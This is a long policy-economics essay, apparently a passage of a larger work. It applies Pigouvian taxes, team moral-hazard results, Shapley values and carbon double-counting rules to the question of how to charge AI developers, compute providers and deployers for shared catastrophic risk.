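In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou argued that markets go wrong when part of the cost of an activity falls on outsiders. A factory that doesn't pay for the damage its smoke does will produce too much smoke. For each unit of pollution, a Pigouvian tax charges the factory the cost of the harm that one more unit would do. The factory then cuts pollution wherever doing so costs less than the harm it prevents.

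The harm from one more unit of pollution depends on how much pollution there already is. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, give the example of a factory where each extra unit of output now does 50 cents of damage, but would do only 20 cents if the factory installed the right smoke controls. The correct tax is 20 cents, the damage at the efficient level of pollution, because a tax of 50 cents would make the factory cut back too far. The regulator therefore has to estimate the damage at a level of pollution that nobody has yet observed.

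Since the rate depends on the last unit, the revenue usually differs from the total damage. If D(E) is the damage from E units of pollution, the rate is the slope D′(E), and the revenue is E × D′(E). Suppose that the efficient level is 3 units in both of these cases:

| Damage, D(E) | Total damage at E = 3 | Rate per unit | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| E² | 9 | 6 | 18 |
| 100(1 − e^−E) | about 95 | about 5 | about 15 |

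In the first case each unit does more harm than the one before, so taxing every unit at the last one's rate collects twice the total damage. In the second, the first unit does harm of 63 and the third only about 9, and the tax collects less than a sixth of the damage. Both taxes are correct, because their purpose is to change what polluters do next. *Externalities as Commodities*, a comment on a debate of the early 1970s, recounts how the economist Trenery Dolbear reached the general result that we shouldn't expect a unit tax on pollution both to be efficient and to compensate the victims exactly. So if counterfactual charges don't add up to the total risk, that alone isn't evidence that they give bad incentives.

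### When damage levels off

The second damage curve resembles the three-developer example, in which the first unguarded release creates all the risk. Whether 3 units is the efficient level depends on how much the polluters gain from each unit. Suppose they gain 20 per unit and can't emit more than 3 units.

| Pollution | Polluters' gain | Damage | Net result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
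| 1 | 20 | 63 | −43 |
| 2 | 40 | 86 | −46 |
| 3 | 60 | 95 | −35 |

The best outcome is no pollution at all. But a regulator who starts at 3 units and removes only one makes things worse, since the cut costs the polluters 20 and prevents only 9 of damage. Removing two units is also worse than removing none.

A tax set at current conditions has the same defect. At 3 units, the last bit of pollution seems to do little harm, so the rate is 5, and polluters who gain 20 from each unit keep polluting. If the regulator had set the rate when the air was clean, it would have been 100, and nobody would have polluted. Each rate keeps pollution at the level used to set that rate, much as counterfactual charges can keep either three guarded models or three unguarded ones on the market.

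The usual case for the tax assumes that each extra unit of pollution does at least as much harm as the last, and that each further cut costs at least as much. Under these conditions, called convexity, an outcome that no small change can improve is the best one overall. *Detrimental externalities and nonconvexities in the production set* (Baumol and Oates, 2012; first printed in 1988) shows that strong enough harms break convexity, so society must choose among several locally best outcomes. Taxes can affect which of these the economy reaches, but they can't remove the bad ones, which result from the technology. Prices may even lead the economy away from the best outcome.

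Pigou's rule still gives the right answer in the example if the regulator knows that zero is the efficient level, because the rate at zero is 100. The regulator can't discover the efficient level by repeatedly resetting the tax to match current damage. Baumol and Oates warned in their 1971 article that this process might never reach the right tax.

One fix, which Kaplow and Shavell (2002) propose in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, is a tax schedule equal to the total harm at every level of pollution. A single factory that emitted all 3 units would owe 95 and gain 60, so it would stop. The regulator needs to know the harm, but not what it costs the factory to prevent it.

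The repair works less well when three factories emit one unit each. If each pays for what its own unit adds to the other two, it owes about 9 and gains 20, so all three continue. Likewise, an AI developer that owned all three unguarded models would owe for the full 3% risk, but three separate owners would owe nothing. Kaplow and Shavell expect separate firms to learn to predict a tax that depends on their combined pollution, and soon to behave almost efficiently. But they assume that marginal harm rises with pollution. In a footnote on tradable permits, they concede that where harm isn't convex, gradual adjustment may stop at an outcome that is only locally best.

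### Whether the replacement pays too

Pigou's tax is based on the harm that one more unit of pollution adds, whoever emits it. Defenders of counterfactual charges could cite Pigou because their charge is also based on added harm, but they measure what a whole company adds. Suppose that each tonne of pollution does $50 of harm, however much there is, and that if one steelworks closed, a second would make the same steel with the same pollution. The first steelworks would owe $50 a tonne under Pigou's tax and nothing under a counterfactual charge.

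The steelworks gets no discount for being replaceable, because its replacement would also pay $50 a tonne. Whichever steelworks gets the order, the price of the steel includes the charge for the harm, and customers who don't value the steel that highly will buy less of it. If the regulator gave both steelworks a discount because each could replace the other, neither would pay anything.

The discount makes sense when the tax covers only one of the two steelworks. Suppose that 80% of the production the taxed steelworks gives up moves to its untaxed rival, which economists call leakage. Each tonne of pollution the taxed steelworks avoids by producing less then lowers total pollution by 0.2 tonnes, which prevents $10 of harm. A $50 tax could make it give up production worth $45 for each tonne avoided, even though this prevents only $10 of harm. A tax of about $10 a tonne would allow for the leakage.

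The same reasoning settles part of the dispute over AI. If a regulator can charge every developer, it has no reason to discount one developer's charge on the grounds that attackers would otherwise switch to a rival, since the rival would be charged for those attacks. It should give that discount if it can reach only one developer. The right charge therefore depends largely on how many developers are out of reach, including foreign companies that publish their models' weights.

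Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of possible AI taxes, warn that companies might move their computing abroad to places with lower taxes. When a tax makes a company switch to something else, they count this as a success only if total harm falls, rather than moving outside the tax. For harms that grow with use, they would place the tax close to the customer. For harms that are hard to reverse, such as the unrestricted availability of unguarded frontier models, they would tax the developer's own activity.

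A tax on use can also fail to cover a danger that exists before anyone uses the product. *The Limitations of Pigouvian Taxes as a Long-Run Remedy for Externalities* (Carlton and Loury, 1980) gives the example of a steel furnace that pollutes when it starts up, however little steel it then makes. Suppose each company does 2 units of damage by operating at all and 1 more for each unit of output. Four companies that make 3 units each do 20 units of damage, and two companies that make 6 each do 16. A tax of 1 per unit of output raises 12 in both cases, so it gives the industry no reason to produce the same output with fewer companies. Carlton and Loury show that adding a fixed charge or subsidy for each company solves the problem, and that the tax alone is enough if damage depends only on the industry's total output. The risk that a model will escape human control starts when the model exists,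 so a charge per query would need to be combined with a fixed charge per model.

### The charges as prices

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. Each percentage point of yearly risk then has an expected cost of $1 billion, and a regulator bills the three developers at that rate. The table shows how much one developer would save each year by guarding its model, if attackers spread evenly over the unguarded models.

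| Unguarded rivals | Saving under the counterfactual charge | Saving under path share | Saving under standalone risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | $0 | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| One | $0 | $1.5 billion | $3 billion |
| None | $3 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |

Suppose all three models start out unguarded and safeguards cost each developer $0.8 billion a year. Society would benefit if all three developers adopted them, because $2.4 billion of safeguards would prevent $3 billion of expected harm. Under the counterfactual rule, no developer has an incentive to adopt them first. Path shares provide that incentive because each developer saves more than the safeguards cost: the first to adopt them saves $1 billion, the second $1.5 billion and the third $3 billion. The Shapley value gives the same charges here, and so the same incentive.

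If the safeguards cost $2 billion each, all three cost $6 billion and prevent $3 billion of harm. Charges based on standalone risk would still lead every developer to buy them. Path shares would not, but they can also cause overspending when costs are uneven. Suppose the safeguards cost the three developers $0.9 billion, $1.4 billion and $2.9 billion. The first buys its safeguard to avoid a $1 billion charge, and its attackers move to the other two models. That raises the second developer's charge to $1.5 billion, so it buys its safeguard too. The third then faces the full $3 billion charge and does the same. Together they spend $5.2 billion to prevent $3 billion of harm, because the first two avoided their charges by sending attackers to other models, which did not reduce the total harm.

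The counterfactual charge avoids this error because it ranks each developer's options correctly as long as the other developers don't change what they do. So no developer has a reason to leave the outcome that is best for society, but all of them can get stuck in a worse one.

Getting stuck matters more when society sets a risk budget instead of a price. For pollution, Baumol and Oates recommend choosing an acceptable standard, such as a maximum level of sulphur dioxide in a city's air, and raising a uniform tax until the air meets it. The factories that can cut pollution most cheaply then cut the most. They cite a case in which such taxes would have achieved the same water quality as direct controls at about half the cost.

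A regulator could try this with the 1% budget. If safeguards cost each developer $2 billion, all three will adopt them only when the rate exceeds $2 billion a point for a charge on path shares, or about $0.67 billion a point for a charge on standalone risk. No rate is high enough for the counterfactual charge, because the amount it multiplies is zero. The regulator would also have trouble knowing when to stop raising the rate, because it couldn't measure the risk after each rise as a city can measure its air. It would have to rely on checking each developer's safeguards.

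### Bills that must add up

The path shares above respond to each developer's conduct because the regulator can see who has safeguards. Often, though, it could see only the total, for example when investigators know an attack used an AI model but can't tell whose. It would then have to base every bill on that total.

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied this problem for people who produce something together. The central theorem is that no rule for dividing the output exactly among the members can make them all choose the efficient effort. For AI developers who share a loss L, let sᵢ(L) be developer i's bill. An exact division requires

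s₁(L) + s₂(L) + … + sₙ(L) = L for every L

A developer makes the right effort only if its bill falls by a dollar whenever its effort lowers the loss by a dollar. Each bill must therefore have a slope of 1, so the n slopes must add up to n. But if the bills always add up to L, their slopes add up to 1, so both conditions can hold only if n is 1.

This argument assumes that the bills change smoothly, but a regulator could use a rule with sudden jumps. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of notes that fills gaps in Holmstrom's proof, explains why jumps don't help. Nobody can see who made too little effort, so any shortfall has to bring every member a penalty large enough to deter it. Deterring n members therefore takes total penalties of about n times the shortfall, but under an exact division the penalties add up to only the shortfall itself.

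The reduction in effort can be large. Suppose three developers share an expected loss of $900 million a year, and each can lower it by $a million at a cost of $a²/200 million. The efficient choice is a = 100, which costs each developer $50 million and brings the loss down to $600 million. If they split the loss equally, each saves only a third of what its effort achieves, so each chooses a ≈ 33 and the loss falls only to about $800 million. Schemes that make developers share liability for one another's catastrophes may weaken incentives in this way if the shares don't depend on conduct.

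Charging each developer the whole loss restores the efficient effort, but the regulator then collects $1.8 billion for a loss of $600 million. It could give each developer a fixed refund of $400 million, so that the bills add up to the loss as long as every developer makes the efficient effort. If one developer makes less effort and the loss rises to $700 million, each owes $300 million, and the regulator collects $900 million. Someone outside the group has to keep the extra $200 million, because refunding it to the developers would weaken the incentive. Holmstrom sees a distinct role for an owner outside the team in running schemes that don't balance, and a government could have that role here.

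Border describes another unbalanced scheme, in which members receive fixed payments if output reaches the target and nothing otherwise. The equivalent for developers is a fine of, say, $60 million each if the loss exceeds $600 million. Each developer then prefers to spend $50 million if it expects the others to do the same. If it expects them to do nothing, it also expects to be fined whatever it does, so it saves its money.

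Charging everyone the whole total fails for the same reason in the three-developer example. When all three models are unguarded, each developer owes for the full 3% whether or not it adds safeguards, so the charge gives it no more incentive to add them than a counterfactual charge of zero. A charge based on standalone risk is just as large, but it falls to zero when the developer guards its model.

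Holmstrom's result need not hold when better information is available. *How to share it out* (2017) describes a rule that divides the output exactly and still produces efficient effort, provided someone can verify a ranking of the members' efforts, even an imprecise one. Outside assessors may find it easier to rank developers' safeguards than to measure the risk each developer poses. But the paper's result assumes that each extra unit of effort achieves no more than the one before. The three-developer example does not meet this condition, because the first two sets of safeguards achieve nothing and the third removes the whole risk.

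### Harms that no company can pay for

A price also gives the right incentive only if the company can pay it. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and a developer with a path share of 1% owns $500 billion. It creates $100 billion of expected harm a year, but if it pays only after a catastrophe, its expected bill is $5 billion, so it would refuse to spend $10 billion on a safeguard that removed the whole risk. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues that a legal cap on liability encourages carelessness less than it might seem to, because a company's solvency already limits what it can pay.

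Compulsory insurance would make developers pay some of the cost in advance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, favours a mandate that leads the major developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally one they own together, for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. An insurer that pays only for harm done through its client's systems would base the premium on something close to path share. But the insurer can't pay more than it owns either, so it has no reason to charge for losses beyond that.

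A government fee paid in advance, such as the indemnity fee for each training run that Trout proposed in 2024, can cover the whole expected harm. The fee must depend on safeguards as well as size. Trout points out that American nuclear operators paid indemnity fees based on a plant's maximum power output, which gave them no reason to run the plant more carefully. The fee can deter recklessness even if nobody could compensate the victims. This matters because, as Trout notes, governments couldn't pay the damages from an existential catastrophe either.

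At $100 billion a year, however, the fee in the example would take a fifth of everything the developer owns. A developer that couldn't reduce its risk would soon have to close, so the fee would work much like a ban. Kaplow and Shavell treat a fixed limit as equivalent to a tax that is zero up to the limit and prohibitive above it. They generally prefer a tax equal to expected harm, because companies know better than the state what it costs them to reduce the harm.

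That preference is harder to apply to AI catastrophes. Expected harm is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by its cost, and Faivre and Cen consider the probability inherently speculative. The cost is no easier to settle. If one regulator values a catastrophe at $10 trillion and another at $100 trillion, the second will charge ten times as much for the same probability. With a limit of 1% a year, regulators don't have to put a price on catastrophe, but they still have to estimate its probability.

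## Double counting across developers, compute providers and deployers

So far, only AI developers have drawn on the risk budget, but a catastrophe usually depends on other companies too. A compute provider supplies the chips or data centres that train and run a model, and a deployer builds the model into a product. One developer can often replace another, but a data centre can't replace a model. Companies at different stages of a supply chain are therefore mostly complements, and the counterfactual charges for complements add up to more than the total risk.

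Suppose one developer, one compute provider and one deployer are each necessary for a 3% yearly risk. Removing any one of them removes the whole risk, so each has a counterfactual charge of 3% and the charges sum to 9%. Each company's standalone risk is zero, and its Shapley value is 1%.

### One compute provider and three developers

Real industries combine both structures. Leaving deployers aside, suppose the three interchangeable developers all rent computing from the same provider and cannot operate without it. The risk is 3% if the provider and at least one developer are active, and zero otherwise. Removing the provider eliminates the risk, so the provider's counterfactual charge is 3%. Removing any one developer leaves the risk at 3%, so each developer's charge is zero.

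Under the Shapley value, the provider adds 3% unless it arrives first, which happens in a quarter of the orders, so its charge is 2.25%. A developer adds 3% only if the provider arrives first and that developer second. This happens in one out of twelve orders, so each developer's charge is 0.25%.

The counterfactual charges in this example add up to 3%, which is exactly right, but only by luck. When a catastrophe needs every stage of a chain, and the companies within each stage are interchangeable, a company has a counterfactual charge only if it is alone at its stage. The sum is then

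3% × number of stages with only one company

With one provider, one deployer and three developers, the counterfactual charges sum to 6%. If a second provider and a second deployer enter the market, the sum falls to zero. The true risk is 3% in every case, so the sum depends on how many bottlenecks the industry has.

Mergers change the charges as well:

| Market | Counterfactual charges | Shapley charges |
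|---|---|---|
| One provider, three developers | Provider 3%, developers 0% | Provider 2.25%, developers 0.25% each |
| The provider merges with one developer | Merged firm 3%, other developers 0% | Merged firm 3%, other developers 0% |
| Two providers, three developers | All 0% | Providers 0.90% each, developers 0.40% each |
| One of the two providers merges with one developer | All 0% | Merged firm 1.75%, other provider 0.75%, other developers 0.25% each |

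When the only provider merges with a developer, their combined Shapley charge rises from 2.5% to 3%, because the merged firm can create the whole risk alone and the other developers still can't create any of it without the merged firm. With two providers, the same kind of merger raises the combined charge from 1.3% to 1.75%. A merger between two interchangeable developers instead lowers their combined charge. Shapley charges therefore give companies a reason to buy their rivals and sell their data centres, although neither step would make anyone safer.

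This matters because Google, Amazon and Microsoft develop models and also rent computing to other developers. Ciardiello, Genovese and Simpson (2018), in *A unified cooperative model for environmental costs in supply chains*, define a stability condition for such cases. Roughly, when a firm splits in two, the halves' combined charge should be higher than the firm's was, so that it gains nothing by splitting. A weaker condition is that the split should not raise anyone else's charge. The Shapley charges in the AI example meet neither condition. If the merged firm in the second row splits, the halves' combined charge is 2.5%, down from 3%, and the other two developers' charges rise from zero to 0.25% each.

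A regulator could avoid this by charging activities instead of firms. The computing business would have a charge of 2.25% and each development business 0.25%, whoever owned them. But the higher charge for a merged firm reflects a real change, because a single management now controls everything the catastrophe requires. The merged firm also has a conflict of interest if a regulator relies on it to refuse computing to reckless developers, because it then decides whether its own competitors can operate.

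### Why carbon accounts count the same tonne several times

Companies that report greenhouse gas emissions face the same overlap and mostly accept it. Their reports divide emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as its furnaces and trucks. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, upstream (from what it buys) and downstream (from what happens to what it sells).

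Suppose a power station burns coal and releases one tonne of carbon dioxide. The station's owner reports that tonne under scope 1. A steelworks that bought the electricity reports it under scope 2, and a carmaker that bought the steel reports it under scope 3. The company that mined the coal also reports it under scope 3, as emissions from the use of its product, so the four companies report four tonnes in total.

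Different companies can count the same scope 3 emissions, so adding up all companies' figures doesn't give the world's emissions. GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the 15 scope 3 categories are designed so that a single company doesn't count the same emissions in two of them. A company can therefore add up its own figures.

The advantage of double counting is that every company with some influence over a tonne of emissions has a reason to use that influence. A carmaker can't rebuild the power station that supplies its steelworks, but it can buy from a steelworks that uses cleaner electricity. If only the power station reported the tonne, the carmaker's reported emissions would be the same whichever steel it bought.

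The amount of double counting depends on how many companies share the work. Suppose four companies in a supply chain each emit 100 tonnes, and each reports its own emissions plus those of all its suppliers. They report 100, 200, 300 and 400 tonnes, for a total of 1,000, but actual emissions are only 400. If eight companies do the same work and emit 50 tonnes each, actual emissions are still 400, but the reported total rises to 1,800. *On the Promise and Pitfalls of Optimizing Embodied Carbon* (2023) shows the same effect by dividing one chain's work among nine companies instead of five. It also warns that several companies can claim the same reduction, so the total reported reduction can exceed the real one.

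### When double counting improves incentives

*Double Counting in Supply Chain Carbon Footprinting* goes further, arguing that a regulator setting a carbon tax should sometimes count emissions more than once. In its model, a supply chain is made up of processes, and any combination of companies may be able to influence each process's emissions. To get every company to make the right effort to cut emissions, the regulator must assign more emissions in total than the chain produces, even if the tax rate equals the true social cost of carbon. An earlier version by Caro, Corbett and colleagues, *Carbon-Optimal and Carbon-Neutral Supply Chains*, calls the usual focus on avoiding double counting "misguided" when the purpose is to set incentives.

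A company that pays only part of a loss makes too little effort to reduce it, as Holmstrom found for teams. Suppose a developer, a compute provider and a deployer contribute to the same risk, and each percentage point of that risk costs $1 billion a year. The deployer could lower the risk from 3% to 2% by monitoring its users, at a cost of $0.6 billion. If the three companies split the cost of the risk equally, monitoring would save the deployer only about $0.33 billion, so it would not pay for it. If each company owed the full cost of the risk, the deployer would save $1 billion and would pay for monitoring.

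Counterfactual charges therefore give a good incentive, but they take $9 billion from a chain that does $3 billion of expected harm. If the chain is worth $5 billion a year to its members and customers, society gains $2 billion by keeping it, yet the charges would shut it down. A fixed refund of $6 billion would prevent that, as it does for teams.

If the regulator insists that the charges add up to the true total, there is a case for using the Shapley value. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues study supply chains in which the regulator doesn't know what it costs each supplier to cut pollution. In their model, all rules that add up to the true total give imperfect incentives, but the Shapley value minimizes the largest possible departure from the socially best level of pollution.

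### Who has duties along the AI chain

Current rules fall mainly on developers. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act also requires deployers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to arrange human oversight and monitor how the system performs, though these duties start later. Some suppliers of parts and services for high-risk systems must share technical information with the system's maker. But a company does not take on the developer's duties merely by renting out computing power.

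California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. The law has no similar duties for compute providers or for businesses that build products on somebody else's model. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to check who their biggest customers were and be able to shut down those customers' models, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

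Nvidia, best known for supplying chips to the rest of the chain, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The other signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that under the accord, companies "training and deploying" frontier models should have internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Nvidia trains some of its own models, so the wording can apply to it. But all four measures concern a company's own models, and none requires Nvidia to check what its customers do with its chips.

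Each signatory has since agreed to form its monitoring team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest compute providers, did not sign the accord, though they attended the White House lunch where it was agreed (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

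In the example with one provider and three developers, the provider would therefore bear most or all of the charge but have few or no duties as a provider. That may be reasonable if developers know much more about their models' dangers, but it also means that regulators are not using the one company that could stop all three developers at once.

### Charging one point in the chain

The simplest way to avoid double counting along a chain is to charge a single stage. IS4IE's *Slicing the Economy to Identify Supply-Chain Impacts* reports a proposal to calculate carbon footprints only for consumer goods, not for anything companies sell to each other. The AI equivalent would be to charge only deployers. But a model can escape from its developer before anyone deploys it, and an attacker who downloads a model's weights can run it without a deployer, so both risks would go uncharged.

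Charging only developers would cover those cases, but three interchangeable developers would still have counterfactual charges of zero. Charging the single compute provider is more promising. Suppose its charge is $3 billion a year and safeguards cost each developer $0.8 billion. The provider could pay $2.4 billion for all three developers' safeguards, make them a condition of service, and save $0.6 billion.

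This works only while the provider is a bottleneck. If a second provider serves developers without safeguards, each provider's counterfactual charge falls to zero. A regulator could restore the incentive by setting the same conditions for both, but not if one is abroad or if attackers can run a published model on their own machines.

A company that pays for the whole chain may also struggle to motivate the others. *Double Counting in Supply Chain Carbon Footprinting* considers a leading company that offsets all of its chain's emissions and recovers some of the cost from the other companies through contracts. The contracts must assign the companies more emissions in total than the chain produces to get the right effort from everyone.

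Another scheme, the E-liability system, moves the charge along the supply chain. Kaplan and Ramanna proposed it in 2021, and *AI-driven E-Liability Knowledge Graphs* (2023) describes it. Each company measures the emissions from making its product and transfers them to the buyer's account with each sale. A mining company's emissions pass to a shipping company, then to a steel company, and eventually to the buyer of a car made with the steel. Each tonne is in only one account at a time. This works because the mine's emissions can be measured and don't depend on how the ore is used. An hour of computing has no comparable amount of catastrophic risk, because the risk depends on which model the customer runs and what safeguards it has.

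### Dividing the risk within the chain

Since 2016, Canada's federal government has pledged to consider upstream emissions when it assesses fossil fuel projects. *Consistent Allocation of Emission Responsibility in Fossil Fuel Supply Chains* points out that a regulator could reject a project if those emissions exceed a fixed maximum. If several companies in the supply chain each carry the same emissions in full, double counting distorts the comparison with that maximum.

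The paper proposes the nucleolus, the rule that makes the worst-treated group as well off as possible, and applies it to a planned expansion of the Trans Mountain pipeline. The nucleolus is appealing partly because it has a consistency property that matters when a supply chain crosses several jurisdictions. AI supply chains also cross jurisdictions, since a developer in one country may rent a data centre in another and sell to deployers in a third.

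Dividing the risk keeps the total correct, but the regulator has to compare the total, not each share, with the budget. In the chain of three companies, each Shapley charge is 1%, which is exactly the budget. A regulator that checked the companies one at a time would approve all of them, although together they create a 3% risk. If the same risk required six companies, each share would be 0.5%, so a longer chain would look safer even though the total risk was the same.

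### Keeping separate ledgers

A regulator could instead record who is responsible for each danger separately from the total. Ciardiello and colleagues model pollution this way. They list every process in a supply chain, its environmental cost and the companies responsible for it. A group's cost is the total cost of all processes for which at least one member is responsible, with each process counted once.

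For AI, the list would contain ways in which a catastrophe could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two:

| Route to catastrophe | Yearly risk | Companies responsible |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker uses developer A's model through a deployer's product, running on rented computing | 2% | Developer A, deployer, compute provider |
| An attacker downloads developer B's model and runs it on private machines | 1% | Developer B |

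If the two routes never lead to a catastrophe in the same year, the total risk is 3%. The responsibility record would show 2% for each of the three companies on the first route and 1% for developer B. Those entries add up to 7%, which does no harm as long as nobody compares that sum with the budget. The regulator compares the budget with the 3% total, which it gets by adding up routes instead of companies.

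Each company can still see how much risk it could help to prevent. If the deployer's monitoring halves the risk from the first route, the total falls to 2% and all three companies' entries fall by one point. The regulator must record this as a reduction of one point, not three. It also can't assume that withdrawing developer A's model would remove the full 2%, since some attackers might download developer B's model instead.

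Separate ledgers avoid double counting while keeping the incentive it provides, but somebody must estimate the risk from every route. The auditors that the White House signatories have agreed to hire could supply part of the responsibility record, because each will examine one company's controls. None of them has the job of adding up the risk across companies, and a route that passes through three companies may look safe to three auditors who each see only one stage.
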